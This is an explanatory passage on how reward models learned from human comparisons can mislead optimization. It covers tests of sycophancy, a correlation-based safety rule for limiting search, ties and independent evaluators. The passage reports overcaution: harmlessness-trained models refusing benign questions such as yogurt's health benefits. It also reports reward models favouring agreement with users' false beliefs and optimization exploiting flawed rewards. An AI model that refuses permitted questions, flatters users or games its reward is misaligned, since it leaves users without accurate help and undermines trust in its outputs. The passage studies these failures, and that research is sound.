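Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models trained on human comparisons favor agreement with the user. They used quiz questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with the reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

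The researchers then had a language model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen reply agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward favored agreement and less often on the others. The researchers had produced the agreeing and correcting replies with different instructions, so the reward models may have responded partly to tone. The experiment also started from already trained reward models, so it didn't measure the raters' bias directly.

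Designers could penalize replies that agree with a false belief. In the uniform example, a penalty of 0.20 would exactly cancel the growth. Shapira and colleagues derived this correction but didn't test it, and it requires a program that can reliably detect agreement.

### Testing the outputs that optimization selects

Designers can measure agreement on the outputs a system selects after optimization, as well as on ordinary samples. The optimized outputs matter because, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains, a reward model has to remain reliable on the outputs that optimization favors.

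The drawer study supports this. In 11 of 13 settings, the reward model's correlation with the true reward on the planner's own variants helped predict the initial effect of search to within 6%. Bakshi and Bose turned this into a safety rule. Someone ranks 100 pairs of variants, and the share $c$ on which the reward model agrees gives an estimate of the correlation:

$$\hat\rho = \sin\left(\pi\left(c - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)$$

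The planner searches less when the estimate is low, and not at all when it is zero or negative. When the researchers ranked the pairs by true return, this rule switched the search off in all 50 runs with the model trained on human labels, so the drawer opened every time. The test prevented harm but did not make the labels useful.

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, calculates that if people prefer a new chatbot's answers 56% of the time, a designer needs about 730 decided comparisons to detect that preference reliably. A small test that finds no difference therefore doesn't show that two models are equally good.

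### Recording ties

When the two researchers ranked the planner's variants themselves, each called about 70% of the pairs ties. Leaving out ties inflates a reward model's score just as it inflates a rater's. If the model agrees with a person on 24 of 30 decided pairs, its agreement is 80% and its estimated correlation is 0.81. If it does no better than chance on the 70 tied pairs, its agreement over all 100 pairs is 59% and the estimate falls to 0.28.

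With one researcher's rankings and no correction for ties, the safety rule allowed too much search, and the drawer opened in 5 of 10 runs. With a correction based on the share of ties, the drawer opened in all 10. Lee found the same pattern in ratings of chatbots. Ties were concentrated where two models were nearly equal, so leaving them out exaggerated the differences between models.

Ties can also train a reward model to ignore irrelevant features. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) added pairs of equally good answers that differed only in features that shouldn't matter. This reduced the trained models' reliance on those features. More comparisons of the original kind would not have removed that reliance. However, the researchers constructed these pairs to be equal in quality, while a person who answers "can't tell" may have missed a real difference, as in the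 drawer example.

The effect of ties on training also varies. *RENEW* (2026) trained programs to predict what would happen in mazes and puzzles, and found that including exact ties made a small and inconsistent difference. Recording ties at least lets designers see how many comparisons were too close for the raters. They can then decide whether to get a measurement or a better view of those pairs.

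### Using an independent evaluator

One researcher had labeled the reward model's training data and also ranked the variants, which led to 5 successes in 10 runs. When the other researcher ranked the variants, the planner barely searched and the drawer opened in all 10 runs.

Bakshi and Bose show mathematically why the choice of evaluator matters. An evaluator's mistakes lower the measured agreement and make the rule more cautious if they are unrelated to the reward model's errors, but mistakes shared with the model raise agreement and can make the rule allow too much search. For example, if someone overlooks a gap between the hand and the handle while labeling, the reward model may learn the same mistake, and that person's later rankings would then agree with the model's error.

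The experiment doesn't prove that shared mistakes caused the difference between the two researchers. It used only one set of rankings from each, and correcting for ties was enough to fix the results for the first set.

Training several reward models on the same labels is a poor substitute for an independent evaluator. Bakshi and Bose trained five, and their true error was up to 2.8 times what their disagreement suggested, because the models shared mistakes.

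A separately trained reward model can expose such an error. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes how language models trained with a strong emphasis on harmlessness refused to answer questions such as what health benefits yogurt has. The reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, while the separately trained one penalized them.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that the person who writes a request to a chatbot should not also label the replies, because a writer with a false belief may favor answers that repeat it. They haven't tested this, and separating the roles has a drawback, since the writer knows best what the request was for.

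### Collecting new labels during training

Designers can also ask for labels on the behavior that optimization produces. In the drawer study, Bakshi and Bose used half of their 500 synthetic labels on the planner's own runs. Under hard search, the average return rose from 504 to 834, and the drawer opened in 8 of 10 runs, up from 11 of 20. When the planner also penalized plans on which five reward models disagreed, the return was 975 and the drawer opened in every run. Collecting 2,000 labels in advance gave about the same result.

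Tien and colleagues had less success. They repeatedly trained a robot, labeled comparisons of ten of its latest runs with one another and with older recordings, and updated the reward model. After 50 rounds, the robot still performed poorly, even though the reward model's error on test pairs remained very low. The difference may be that these robots could move much further from their recorded behavior, while the drawer planner could only try variations on a policy that already worked.

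Both tests used synthetic labels, so they show what new labels can do when the labeler knows the true reward. Human raters can rate strange behavior lower, as they did in the Atari games, but only if they recognize it as bad.
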